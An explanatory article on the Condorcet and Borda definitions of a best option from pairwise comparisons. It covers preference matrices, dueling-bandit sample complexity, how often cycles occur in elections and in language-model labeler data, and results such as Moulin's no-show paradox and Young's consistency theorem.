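# Condorcet, Borda and Copeland winners: three definitions of the best option, and what goes wrong when one is used in place of another

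## Background: choosing a best option from pairwise comparisons

In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two options and says which is better. The options may be candidates in an election, recipes, rankings from a search engine or answers from a language model. Enough of these judgments will show how every option fares against every other, but which one is best depends on what "best" means. Voting theory has at least three standard definitions: the option that beats every other one (the Condorcet winner), the option with the highest average win rate (the Borda winner) and the option that beats the most others (the Copeland winner). These definitions pick out the same option on some data but not on all, and when they differ, a method that reliably finds one winner can be a poor choice for someone who wants another.

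### Why people compare instead of scoring

It is much easier to say that one likes football more than tennis than to award football 48 points out of 50 and tennis 32, an example from *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015). Yue, Broder and colleagues point out in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* that the taste of food and the quality of search results have no natural unit. Judges who do give scores also differ in how generously they use the scale.

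People can be more accurate when they compare two items than when they score each one, even though scores give more information. Anyone who gives one image 80 and another 60 has also ranked them, whereas a comparison yields a single bit. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks with 100 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Some people answered with numbers, and the others only picked the larger of two. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. For distances between cities, people who gave numbers got the order wrong 46% of the time and took 305 seconds, while people who compared got it wrong 17% of the time and took 84 seconds. Advertising taglines have no right answer, so the researchers counted disagreement instead, and the difference was slight (31%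 for numbers and 29% for comparisons). Comparing had the lower error and the shorter time in all seven tasks, so people evidently do not compare two things by first scoring each. But because a comparison gives less information, Shah and colleagues' analysis found that comparisons give better final estimates only when their noise is low enough to make up for it.

Newer studies with experts mostly point the same way. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts agreed with each other more when comparing. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, gave 51 lawyers legal drafts that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers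 who compared two drafts chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time, in a median of 1.92 minutes. Scores on an expert-written checklist put the drafts in the intended order 54.2% of the time and took 4.73 minutes each. But the better drafts also tended to be longer. After repeating the comparisons with the lengths reversed, the researchers estimated that about two thirds of the above-chance preference for the better draft was associated with length. Length may be part of quality in legal work, but the lawyers may have been faster partly because they simply picked the longer draft.

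Comparing is not always quicker, either. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no clear time savings for image captions, since most of the work is reading and a comparison doubles the amount to read.

A bigger limitation is that comparisons rank options without showing how good they are. The better of two paintings may still be bad, so Zhao and colleagues had to set their 1-to-5 scale using ratings on which their experts agreed. Comparisons also don't show how strongly a judge prefers one option to another. A voter who slightly prefers A to B counts exactly as much as one who would be miserable with B.

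### The preference matrix and its two readings

The results of comparing K options in pairs fit into a K-by-K table, the preference matrix P. Its entry P(i,j) is the probability that option i is preferred to option j, or the share of voters who prefer i. Leaving ties aside, P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1. By convention P(i,i) = 1/2, so K(K−1)/2 numbers determine the whole table. Option i *beats* option j if P(i,j) exceeds 1/2. The *gap* of the pair is the distance of P(i,j) from 1/2. For example, if 60% of voters prefer i to j, i beats j with a gap of 0.1.

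"Probability, or share of voters" covers two different situations. In the first, a number of voters each hold a fixed ranking of all the options, and P(i,j) is the fraction who put i above j. An example with five voters and three options will do for much of what follows:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

We fill in the matrix one pair at a time. Three voters put A above B and two put B above A, so P(A,B) = 3/5 = 0.6 and P(B,A) = 0.4. The same three voters prefer A to C and the other two prefer C, so P(A,C) = 0.6. All five voters put B above C, so P(B,C) = 1 and P(C,B) = 0. Each row below shows the fraction of voters who prefer that row's option to the option in each column.

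| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

A beats both B and C by three votes to two, and B beats C by five votes to none.

In the second situation, judges need not have fixed rankings, and there may be only one judge. The comparison itself is noisy, and P(i,j) is the chance that i wins on a given occasion. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to choose between pairs of chatbot answers, then gave them the same pairs three days later with their earlier choices hidden. The participants preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Even when they had first marked an answer as "much better", they chose it again in only 34 of 46 comparisons. The sample is small, but a person who reverses about a third of their choices is easier to describe with probabilities than with a ranking.

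George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, connect the two readings. Draw a voter at random, ask about one pair, and the share P(i,j) becomes the probability that i wins. Every set of ballots therefore yields a valid table of win probabilities. The reverse does not hold, because ballots always obey a triangle inequality:

P(i,k) ≤ P(i,j) + P(j,k).

To see why, suppose a voter ranks i above k. If j is below i in that voter's ranking, the voter prefers i to j. If j is above i, it is also above k, so the voter prefers j to k. Every voter counted on the left side is therefore counted in at least one term on the right. In the five-voter example, the tightest case is P(B,C) = 1, which equals P(B,A) + P(A,C) = 0.4 + 0.6.

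Win probabilities in general don't have to satisfy this constraint. Rock always beats scissors, scissors always beat paper and paper always beats rock, but no electorate could produce these results, because each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of the three. Less extreme probabilities can also violate the inequality. Suppose E beats A 90% of the time, B beats E 90% of the time and A beats B 55% of the time. Then P(E,A) is 0.90, while P(E,B) + P(B,A) is only 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. A worst-case example built from unconstrained win probabilities may therefore be one that no set of ballots could produce.

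Passing the triangle test does not prove that a matrix came from ballots. George and Dimitrakakis give further necessary conditions and note that the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently for every large matrix. The matrix also holds less information than the ballots, because it records how many voters prefer one option to another but not which voters. In one of their examples, three voters who rank the options 1-2-3, 1-2-3 and 3-2-1 produce the same matrix as three who rank them 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 3-1-2.

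### Learning by duels

So far we have assumed that all the comparisons have already been collected. Usually each comparison takes time or money, and whoever collects them can choose which pair to ask about next. The standard model of this problem is the *dueling bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit." In the older multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler picks one machine per round and sees what it pays. In the dueling version, the learner, normally an algorithm, picks two options per round and sees only which one won, not the payoff of either.

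Yue and colleagues had search engines in mind. A company installing a search engine for a new customer has K ways of ranking the results. It can compare two rankings by mixing their results into one list and seeing which ranking's results get more clicks. Each search is then a duel between two rankings, and using poor rankings in a duel gives a real user worse results.

*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) distinguishes two goals for the learner. The first is to name the winner and stop. It is measured by *sample complexity*, the number of comparisons the learner needs to keep its probability of a wrong answer to at most δ. Every comparison counts equally, as it would for a firm that pays a tasting panel by the question. The second goal is to lose little while learning. It is measured by *regret*, the total shortfall,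 over all rounds, of the options played relative to the best one. Suppose the best option beats x with probability 0.6 and y with probability 0.7. These probabilities exceed 0.5 by 0.1 and 0.2, so under the usual definition a duel between x and y adds their average, 0.15, to the regret. A duel of the best option with itself adds nothing. Yue and colleagues interpret regret as the share of users who would have preferred the best option to what they got. Other definitions of "best" need other measures of shortfall.

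A solution to the first problem can also be used to solve the second. If the learner will face T rounds, it can search for the winner with an error probability of 1/T, then play its answer against itself for the remaining rounds. A wrong answer adds at most about T to the regret but happens with probability 1/T, so mistakes add at most about 1 to the expected regret, and the rest comes from the search.

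Either way, we first need a definition of the best option. With numerical payoffs, it is simply the option with the highest average payoff, but a preference matrix does not by itself determine which option is best.

### Why small gaps are expensive

For nearly every problem in this field, the number of comparisons needed depends mainly on how many it takes to tell which of two options is ahead. Telling a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51 from a fair one, for example, means detecting a gap of 0.01. After n tosses, the share of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. This is 0.05 after 100 tosses, five times the gap, and 0.01 after 2,500 tosses, the same size as the gap. After 10,000 tosses it is 0.005, so 0.51 is two standard deviations above 0.50. In general, the number of comparisons needed grows as one over the square of the gap (here 1/0.01² = 10,000), so halving the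 gap quadruples the number.

An inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding makes this exact enough to use. If the gap is ε, the chance that the better option fails to be ahead after n comparisons is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting that equal to δ gives

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

With an error probability of 5%, a gap of 0.01 requires about 15,000 comparisons. In the five-voter example, asking randomly drawn voters about A and B (gap 0.1) takes about 150 comparisons, and asking them about B and C (gap 0.5) takes 6. The error probability matters much less than the gap. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% less than doubles the number of comparisons. No number of comparisons can resolve an exact tie.

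No method can avoid the quadratic dependence on 1/ε. *Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives* (2011) states the matching lower bound for someone who draws coloured balls and must guess which urn they came from. Any method that is right with probability 1 − η needs at least on the order of ε⁻² ln(1/η) draws, where ε again measures the size of the difference.

In practice the gap is unknown, so the learner cannot calculate n in advance. In the method of Yue and colleagues, the learner keeps a margin of error around the observed win rate, which shrinks as 1/√t after t comparisons, and stops once 1/2 lies outside that margin. Lopsided pairs therefore need fewer comparisons than close ones, and the number of comparisons is still of order 1/ε², times a logarithm. Regret grows only as 1/ε, because each round spent separating two nearly equal options adds little to it. If the runner-up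 is only 0.01 behind the best option, for example, each round adds at most 0.01, so 10,000 rounds add at most 100.

All this concerns a single pair. With K options, the learner must also decide how to divide its comparisons among the pairs, which is still an active research question. In *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) use the gaps between all pairs, not just those that involve the winner.

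### Where the names come from

Ramon Llull, a Majorcan philosopher, described elections by pairwise contests in a treatise of 1299, but his writings on the subject were forgotten until the twentieth century. Nicholas of Cusa proposed a points system in 1435, and Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, devised it independently in 1770. Borda's contemporary the Marquis de Condorcet championed the candidate who wins every head-to-head contest, and showed that such a candidate may not exist. In a 1951 lecture, Arthur Copeland argued for counting contests won, apparently unaware that Llull had already done so. In machine learning, Yue and colleagues introduced the dueling bandit in 2009. They assumed that the options have a true order and that an option's advantage never shrinks as its opponent gets worse, which makes one option best by all three definitions. Urvoy, Clerot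 and colleagues (2013), in *Generic Exploration and K-Armed Voting Bandits*, extended the model to the preferences of a "mixed crowd", where no such order need exist, and so introduced the choice between the three winners to the field. According to *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018), they considered the Borda winner only in their experiments, because they thought it was an easier case that ordinary bandit algorithms could already handle.

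## The Condorcet winner: the option that beats every other

The *Condorcet winner* is the option that beats every other, so each entry against an opponent in its row of the preference matrix is above 1/2. In the five-voter example it is A, even though two voters rank A last.

There can be at most one Condorcet winner. Two would have to beat each other, but P(X,Y) and P(Y,X) add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) uses a weaker definition, which only requires that the winner lose to no other option. Two options that tie with each other and beat the rest would then both qualify. Voting theorists call a winner under this definition a weak Condorcet winner.

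There may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever option the group picks, there is another that two of the three voters prefer. This pattern is called a *cycle*. It can occur even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

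### When one is certain to exist

If there are no ties, a matrix without cycles always has a Condorcet winner. You can find it by starting from any option, moving to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Without cycles, you never return to an earlier option, so you eventually reach one that nothing beats and that, without ties, beats every other. Cycles can't occur when the majorities follow a consistent order, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each option one number r and makes P(i,j) the logistic function of r(i) − r(j), an S-shaped curve that passes through 1/2 when the two numbers are equal. The option with the highest number therefore beats all the others.

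If there are no ties, checking every set of three options is enough to rule out cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three. Suppose W beats X, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats W. If Y beats W, then W, X and Y form a cycle, and if W beats Y, then W, Y and Z do. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

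The best-known guarantee that a Condorcet winner exists, published by the economist Duncan Black in 1948, applies when preferences are *single-peaked*. This means the options fit on a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the others less the farther they are from it in either direction. Room temperature is a typical case. Suppose five people's favourite settings are 18, 19, 20, 22 and 25 degrees. The middle person's favourite, 20, beats any lower setting because the three people who want 20 or more prefer it, and it beats any higher setting because the three who want 20 or less prefer it. The same argument works for any odd number of voters. With an even number, *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that there is always at least a weak Condorcet winner.

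The five-voter example is single-peaked on the line A–B–C. Three voters like A best and two like B best, so the middle voter's favourite is A. The three-voter cycle is not single-peaked on any line, because each option is somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences the middle option of three can never come last. The guarantee also requires that the options vary along only one dimension. In 1976 Richard McKelvey showed that when policies vary along two or more dimensions and any point may be proposed, there is usually no Condorcet winner.

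### How often one exists otherwise

Most published probabilities that a Condorcet winner exists assume an "impartial culture", in which every voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three voters can rank three options in 6³ = 216 ways, of which 12 make a cycle, so a Condorcet winner exists 94.4% of the time. For very large electorates, formulas collected in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, by Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, give 91.2% with three options and 82.5% with four. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) gives about 63% with seven. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari prove that the large-electorate probability falls with every added option and tends to zero.

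The probability that a Condorcet winner exists also tends to zero when a small group ranks a growing number of options. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, worked out how fast, a question that had been open for about fifty years. With three voters and n options, the probability is close to 2.78/√n, or about 28% for 100 options. With more voters it falls faster as n grows, though never faster than about 1/n. Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner*, showed that the probability still tends to zero when the number of voters grows too, even if it grows much faster than the fourth power of the number of options.

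Real voters have more in common than impartial culture assumes. In the Mallows model, each voter's ranking is a noisy copy of one shared ranking. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that, as the electorate grows, the probability that the top option in the shared ranking is the Condorcet winner tends to 1. Sauermann proved that a winner is least likely when voters draw only from the rotations of a single ranking, such as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Some authors had believed that impartial culture was the worst case. For three voters and three options, the probability of a winner is 77.8% with rotations, compared with 94.4% under impartial culture.

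In political elections a Condorcet winner nearly always exists. *BallotRank* (2026) found one in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) found one in all but 13 of 1,171 elections. One exception was a 2021 city council race in Minneapolis, where voters narrowly preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon, Gordon to Robin Wonsley, and Wonsley to Arab.

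Small polls are less likely to have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* found one in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, had earlier found cycles in 17% of its polls with at least 10 votes but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100. Ties can also prevent a strict winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) studied a collection that includes Formula 1 and Tour de France results and rankings of cities. It found a strict winner in 86% of cases and only a weak one in another 8%, so ties explain more than half of the cases without a strict winner. City rankings had a strict winner only 37% of the time.

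MSLR-WEB10k, a Microsoft collection of search queries and documents, contains experts' ratings of the documents but no comparisons between search engines. Researchers have to simulate the comparisons, and whether there is a Condorcet winner depends on how they do it. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) reported that there was none in the data it took from the collection, and *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* repeats this as a fact about the dataset. Papers on dueling bandits often cite the dataset as proof that the Condorcet winner can be missing in practice.

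Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2018), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, used a larger version of the collection to build 136 rankers, each of which sorts documents by a single feature. They compared every pair 400,000 times by mixing the two rankers' results and simulating clicks. Under two of the three standard models of how people click, one ranker beat all the others. Under the third, in which users keep reading after they find a good page, no ranker did. The chance that a random subset of rankers had a winner under this model fell quickly as the subset grew. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), citing earlier work by Zoghi, reported the chance of a winner as above 90% for the subsets it used. It also found that medium-fatty tuna was the clear winner in the sushi preferences of 5,000 Japanese people.

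### Cycles among a language model's responses

Developers of language models ask people, usually called labelers, to compare responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues studied how likely these preferences are to contain a cycle. In their main model, each response has a weight, and a labeler ranks the responses by repeatedly picking one of those left with probability proportional to its weight. With a fixed number of labelers, at least three, and weights that stay within fixed bounds, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This theorem is about randomly drawn rankings, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how often real labelers' preferences form cycles.

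Cycles are hard to avoid. With three labelers, 100 responses and equal weights, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. The 100 responses can be divided into 33 separate triples, and the chance that none of these is a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15%. A cycle therefore exists at least 85% of the time, even without counting the other 161,667 triples.

Adding labelers makes cycles less likely. In this model, a random labeler prefers response i to response j with probability w(i)/(w(i) + w(j)), where w(i) is the weight of response i. In a large enough population, the response with the larger weight therefore always wins, and there are no cycles unless weights are equal. The cycles in the theorem arise when a few labelers compare a great many responses.

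A Condorcet winner can also exist when there is a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses beat one another in a circle while a fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. Without ties, however, a missing winner does imply a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of a winner also tends to zero as the number of responses n grows, but much more slowly, at a rate of about 1/√n for three labelers. In the case above, with 100 responses, a winner still exists about 28% of the time.

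### The case for choosing it

The argument for the Condorcet winner rests on two premises. The first is that a group with only two options should take the one the majority prefers. The second is that other options should not change which of the two is better. Suppose X is the Condorcet winner and the group picks Y. Most members prefer X to Y, so by the first premise X would be the right choice if these were the only two options, and by the second premise X is still better than Y when there are others. Sauermann gives the example of friends choosing a holiday rental. If most of them prefer another rental to the one they are about to book, it makes more sense to book the preferred one.

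People who reject the conclusion have to reject one of the premises. Those who care about how strongly people feel reject the first, because a small majority with a mild preference may outvote a large minority with a strong one. Supporters of the Borda winner usually reject the second, because they think a voter's ranking of the other options is evidence of how the voter compares X with Y.

The second premise also protects a Condorcet winner from most changes to the list of options. Removing a losing option doesn't change the winner, which still beats every remaining option. Adding a *clone* of a losing option, a near-copy that every voter ranks right next to the original, doesn't change the winner either, because anyone who prefers the winner to the original also prefers it to the copy. If C drops out of the five-voter example, or ten copies of C join it, A still wins every contest by three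 votes to two. A new option can change the result only if it ties with or beats the Condorcet winner. This protection doesn't apply when there is no Condorcet winner. For example, removing any one option from a three-way cycle makes one of the other two the winner.

### Objections

The definition ignores the size of the margins. Suppose a company is testing ten designs, and design c beats each of the other nine with probability 0.51. Design b beats c with probability 0.49 and always beats the remaining eight, which are even with one another. The Condorcet winner is c, but *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, which uses a similar example, argues that b would often be the better choice. Ballots can produce these numbers if 51% of voters put c first and b second, and the other 49% put b first and c last. Every voter then ranks b first or second, while nearly half like c least. A small estimation error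 can also change the result, because c would no longer be identified as the Condorcet winner if its estimated probability of beating just one opponent were 0.49.

A defender of c can reply that b's big wins are over eight designs that nobody proposes to use, and that a majority prefers c to b. This argument is convincing if the numbers are shares of voters and each vote should count equally. It is less convincing if the numbers describe noisy judgments of quality, because then b's perfect record against the eight designs is evidence that b is good.

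Another objection is that voters can do better by staying home. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that with four or more options, every rule that always names a single winner, and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, has this flaw for some electorate. His proof supposes a rule without the flaw. If x wins under such a rule and new voters who rank x first turn up, x must still win, or they would have done better to stay home.

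Now suppose that y beats x by 5 votes and never loses to anyone by more than 3. If x won, we could add four voters who rank x first and y second, and x would still have to win. But y would now beat x by 1 vote and everyone else by at least 1, so the rule would have to elect y. Therefore x cannot have won in the first place. In general, x cannot win if some y beats it by at least 2 votes more than y's own worst defeat. Consider these 15 voters:

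| Number of voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | W | Z | Y | X |
| 3 | W | Z | X | Y |
| 5 | Z | X | Y | W |
| 4 | X | Y | W | Z |

W beats Z by 5 votes, and W's worst defeat is by 3, so Z cannot win. Z beats both X and Y by 7, and Z's worst defeat is by 5, so X and Y cannot win either. W therefore wins. Then four more voters arrive who rank the options Y, W, X, Z. Y now beats W by 7, and Y's worst defeat is by 5, so W cannot win. X beats Y by 5, and X's worst defeat is by 3, so Y cannot win. The winner must be X or Z. The four new voters prefer W to both, and W would have won if they had stayed home.

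This example had no Condorcet winner before or after the newcomers arrived. If there is one both times, the problem cannot arise, because a newcomer who prefers the old winner to some other option only adds to the old winner's lead over that option. The flaw therefore lies in how the rules choose when there is no Condorcet winner, a situation that is rare in large elections. Mohsin, Han and colleagues (2023) examined 306 public election datasets and found no such failure for the family of Condorcet rules that includes ranked pairs and minimax. Other rules have the flaw too, including instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices in each round and sometimes misses the Condorcet winner. For instant-runoff voting, *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) put the rate of paradoxes such as this one at roughly 0.5% to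 1.1% of elections in which no candidate had a majority at the start.

When two groups of voters each elect the same option under a Condorcet rule, the merged group can elect a different one. Suppose the first group has six voters, two for each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The three options are in the same position, so the rule needs a tie-break. Say it picks A. In the second group, two voters rank A-C-B and one ranks C-A-B, so A is the Condorcet winner. But among all nine voters, C beats both A and B by five votes to four, so the rule has to elect C. If the tie-break had picked B or C instead, the same example would work with the letters changed, so every Condorcet rule that picks a single winner can fail in this way. The Borda winner never changes like this, and maximal lotteries, which choose at random when there is no Condorcet winner, also avoid the problem.

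As with the no-show problem, this can happen only if at least one group has no Condorcet winner, because an option that beats every other in both groups also beats every other when the groups are merged. A defender of Condorcet rules can add that five of the nine voters prefer C to A, so keeping A because each group chose it separately would overrule them.

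## The Borda winner: the option with the highest average win rate

The *Borda score* of an option is its average win rate against the other options, and the *Borda winner* is the option with the highest score. The score is the average of the option's row in the preference matrix, leaving out its entry against itself. In the five-voter example, A scores (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, B scores (0.4 + 1.0)/2 = 0.7 and C scores (0.4 + 0.0)/2 = 0.2. B is therefore the Borda winner, even though A beats it by three votes to two.

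Some option always has the highest average, so a Borda winner always exists, though several options may tie. In the three-voter cycle, for example, each option wins one contest and loses another by the same margin, so all three score 0.5.

In Borda's own version, each ballot ranking K options gives K−1 points to the voter's first choice, K−2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last.

| | Points from the three A-B-C voters | Points from the two B-C-A voters | Total | Average win rate |
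|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |

Points and average win rates always put the options in the same order. An option gets one point from a ballot for each option the voter ranks below it, so its total is the number of votes it receives across all its head-to-head contests. Dividing that total by the largest possible total, which is K−1 points from each of n voters, gives the average win rate. B, for instance, has 7 points out of a possible 10, an average win rate of 70%. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*, add up an option's head-to-head margins, counting defeats as negative, which gives +2 for A, +4 for B and −6 for C. Each of these numbers is twice the option's points, minus n(K−1), so the order is the same.

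When the matrix describes noisy judgments rather than ballots, the Borda score is the probability that the option beats an opponent drawn at random. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* explains that a learner can therefore estimate the score by matching the option against random opponents, treating each duel as one pull of an arm in a standard multi-armed bandit.

### The pool of opponents

An average win rate depends on who the opponents are. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, make this explicit with a *weighted Borda score*. Give each option j a weight w(j), with the weights adding up to 1. The score of option i is then

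b(i, w) = Σ w(j) P(i,j), summed over all options j.

The sum includes i itself, with P(i,i) = 1/2. When the weights are equal, this adds the same amount to every option's score, so the option with the highest score is still the Borda winner.

If there is a Condorcet winner, putting all the weight on it gives the Condorcet criterion. The Condorcet winner scores 1/2 against itself, and every other option scores less than 1/2 because it loses to the Condorcet winner. An option's shortfall is the Condorcet winner's win rate against it minus 1/2, which is the usual measure of regret in dueling bandits. Suk and Agarwal note that a learner has to identify the Condorcet winner before it can set these weights.

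In the five-voter example, the choice between A and B depends only on the weight of C. Against A, the win rates of A and B are 0.5 and 0.4. Against B, they are 0.6 and 0.5. A is therefore 0.1 ahead in both cases. Against C, B is ahead by 0.4, since it always wins and A wins only 60% of the time. B's overall lead is

0.4 w(C) − 0.1 (1 − w(C)) = 0.5 w(C) − 0.1,

which is positive exactly when C makes up more than 0.2 of the pool. With equal weights its share is 1/3, so B wins. If C's share were 0.1, A would win, without any voter having changed their mind about anything. C itself can't win under any weights, because A does better than C against every opponent.

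### Clones and weak options

If A and B are the only options, A wins by three votes to two. Adding C, which all five voters rank below B, makes B the Borda winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example, with colours as the options, to argue against choosing by Borda score. If a copy of C were also added, the two Cs would make up half the pool, and B's lead in average win rate would grow from about 0.07 to 0.15.

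Clones of A or B have the opposite effect if voters are evenly split between copy and original, because they reduce C's share of the pool. Five people can't split evenly, but a larger electorate in the same proportions can. Adding two copies of B makes C one option in five, a share of exactly 0.2, and A ties with all three Bs. If a third copy of B is added, A wins.

*Cloning in Elections* (2014) explains why copies of B hurt B. Each evenly matched copy of an option gives that option half a point per voter on average, and gives a rival one point from every voter who prefers the rival. The option therefore gains on rivals that it beats and loses ground to rivals that beat it. Someone who wants the option to win needs enough copies for it to overtake the rivals it beats, but few enough that it stays ahead of the rivals that beat it.

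Adding a copy that everyone ranks just below the original is much more effective. Every voter then gives the original an extra point, while a rival gains one only from voters who prefer it to the original. One such copy of A turns the five ballots into three of A-A′-B-C and two of B-C-A-A′, and A wins by 11 points to 9. If B's supporters respond with an inferior copy of B, A and B tie at 14. Enough copies can overturn even a landslide. If 90% of voters prefer X to Y, and Y's supporters add nine inferior copies of Y, X averages 9.0 points per voter and Y averages 9.1. None of these copies would change the Condorcet winner.

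Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, checked whether removing one losing candidate could change the result in 1,070 local elections in Scotland, using only the ballots that ranked every candidate. In 84% of the elections, the Borda winner stayed the same whichever loser was removed, compared with 98% for ranked pairs, a Condorcet rule, and 68% for a simple count of first choices. In another dataset, groups of five people ranked four statements that a language model had written, and no single removal of a loser changed the Borda winner in 78% of cases. Neither dataset came from a Borda election, so nobody had a reason to add options to sway a Borda count, and the rates could be lower where people do.

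### The ten-design example

*Sparse Dueling Bandits* suggests thinking of the ten designs in the example as T-shirt designs that users compare in pairs. Design c narrowly beats every other design and has a Borda score of 0.51. Design b loses narrowly to c but always beats the other eight, so it scores (0.49 + 8)/9 = 0.943. The remaining designs score 0.443 each.

The paper also argues that the choice of b is robust to estimation errors. A small error can make c lose its status as Condorcet winner, but an error of 0.02 in one of b's win rates changes b's average by only about 0.002, and b's average is 0.433 higher than c's.

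But this robustness comes from b's large lead, and not every Borda winner has one. In the five-voter example with two evenly matched copies of B added, A beats each of its four opponents with probability 0.6, so about 150 comparisons per opponent would be enough to show that it is ahead. But A and the three Bs have exactly the same Borda score, so no number of comparisons can separate them on that score, and the smallest error in the estimates can determine which one appears to be the Borda winner.

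The objection about the pool is weaker in the ten-design example than in the five-voter one. Against c and b themselves, c's average win rate is 0.01 higher than b's, but against the other eight designs, b's is 0.49 higher. By the same calculation as before, b has the higher weighted score whenever those eight weak designs have more than 2% of the weight. Whether they deserve any weight depends on what the company will do with the result. If they resemble the shirts that b will compete with in shops, the company wants to know b's record against them. If the company is just deciding whether to replace c with b, only the contest between those two matters.

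### Merging groups of voters

If two groups of voters each elect the same option under the Borda rule, that option also wins when the groups merge, because the option with the most points in each group has the most points in total. A Condorcet rule can reject an option that both groups elected.

In 1974 Peyton Young proved that the Borda rule is the only one with this property, called consistency, and three others, which Goto and Nakada also set out. In full, consistency requires that if two groups of voters have any winners in common, those are exactly the winners when the groups are merged. Neutrality means the rule treats all options alike. Faithfulness means that if there is only one voter, their favourite wins. Cancellation means that if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the options tie.

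Cancellation separates Borda from other points systems. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, cites a later result of Young's that a consistent rule which treats all voters and all options alike must award a fixed number of points for each position on the ballot. Suppose there are two voters, and one ranks A-B-C while the other ranks C-B-A. Every head-to-head contest is a tie, so cancellation requires all three options to have equal totals. A and C each get the points for one first place and one last place, while B gets those for two second places. These totals are equal only if second place is worth halfway between first and last, which is the Borda rule for three options.

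A related theorem covers judges whose answers don't form a ranking. Nitzan and Rubinstein, in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, allowed each individual to prefer i to j, j to k and k to i, and still found that only Borda satisfies a similar set of conditions. This matters for comparison data because people asked about pairs may well answer inconsistently.

The weak point of these theorems is consistency, which Maskin calls a very strong condition because it already rules out everything except points systems. Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no rule for choosing winners can be consistent and also always elect the Condorcet winner. They also found that the conflict disappears if the groups have to agree on a complete ranking and not just a winner. Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with the most individual votes, keeps any ranking that both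 groups choose and also puts the Condorcet winner first. Someone can therefore think that merged groups should respect earlier agreement and still reject Borda.

### Strength of preference

Maskin's argument for Borda is that ballots contain some information about how strongly voters feel. In the five-voter example, the three voters who prefer A to B rank them next to each other, while the two who prefer B to A put C between them. The Borda rule gives A a one-point lead over B on each of the three ballots and B a two-point lead over A on each of the two. B therefore gains 2 × 2 = 4 points on A and loses 3 × 1 = 3, so it wins by one point.

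Counting steps makes sense if we know nothing about the options except how voters rank them. Suppose a voter's utilities for three options are independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. On average, the highest is 0.75, the middle 0.5 and the lowest 0.25. The expected difference between first and last is twice the difference between neighbours, as in Borda points. Maskin makes a much weaker assumption, that the options are interchangeable before we see the ballot, and shows that the expected difference between two options is still larger when a third is ranked between them, though not necessarily twice as large.

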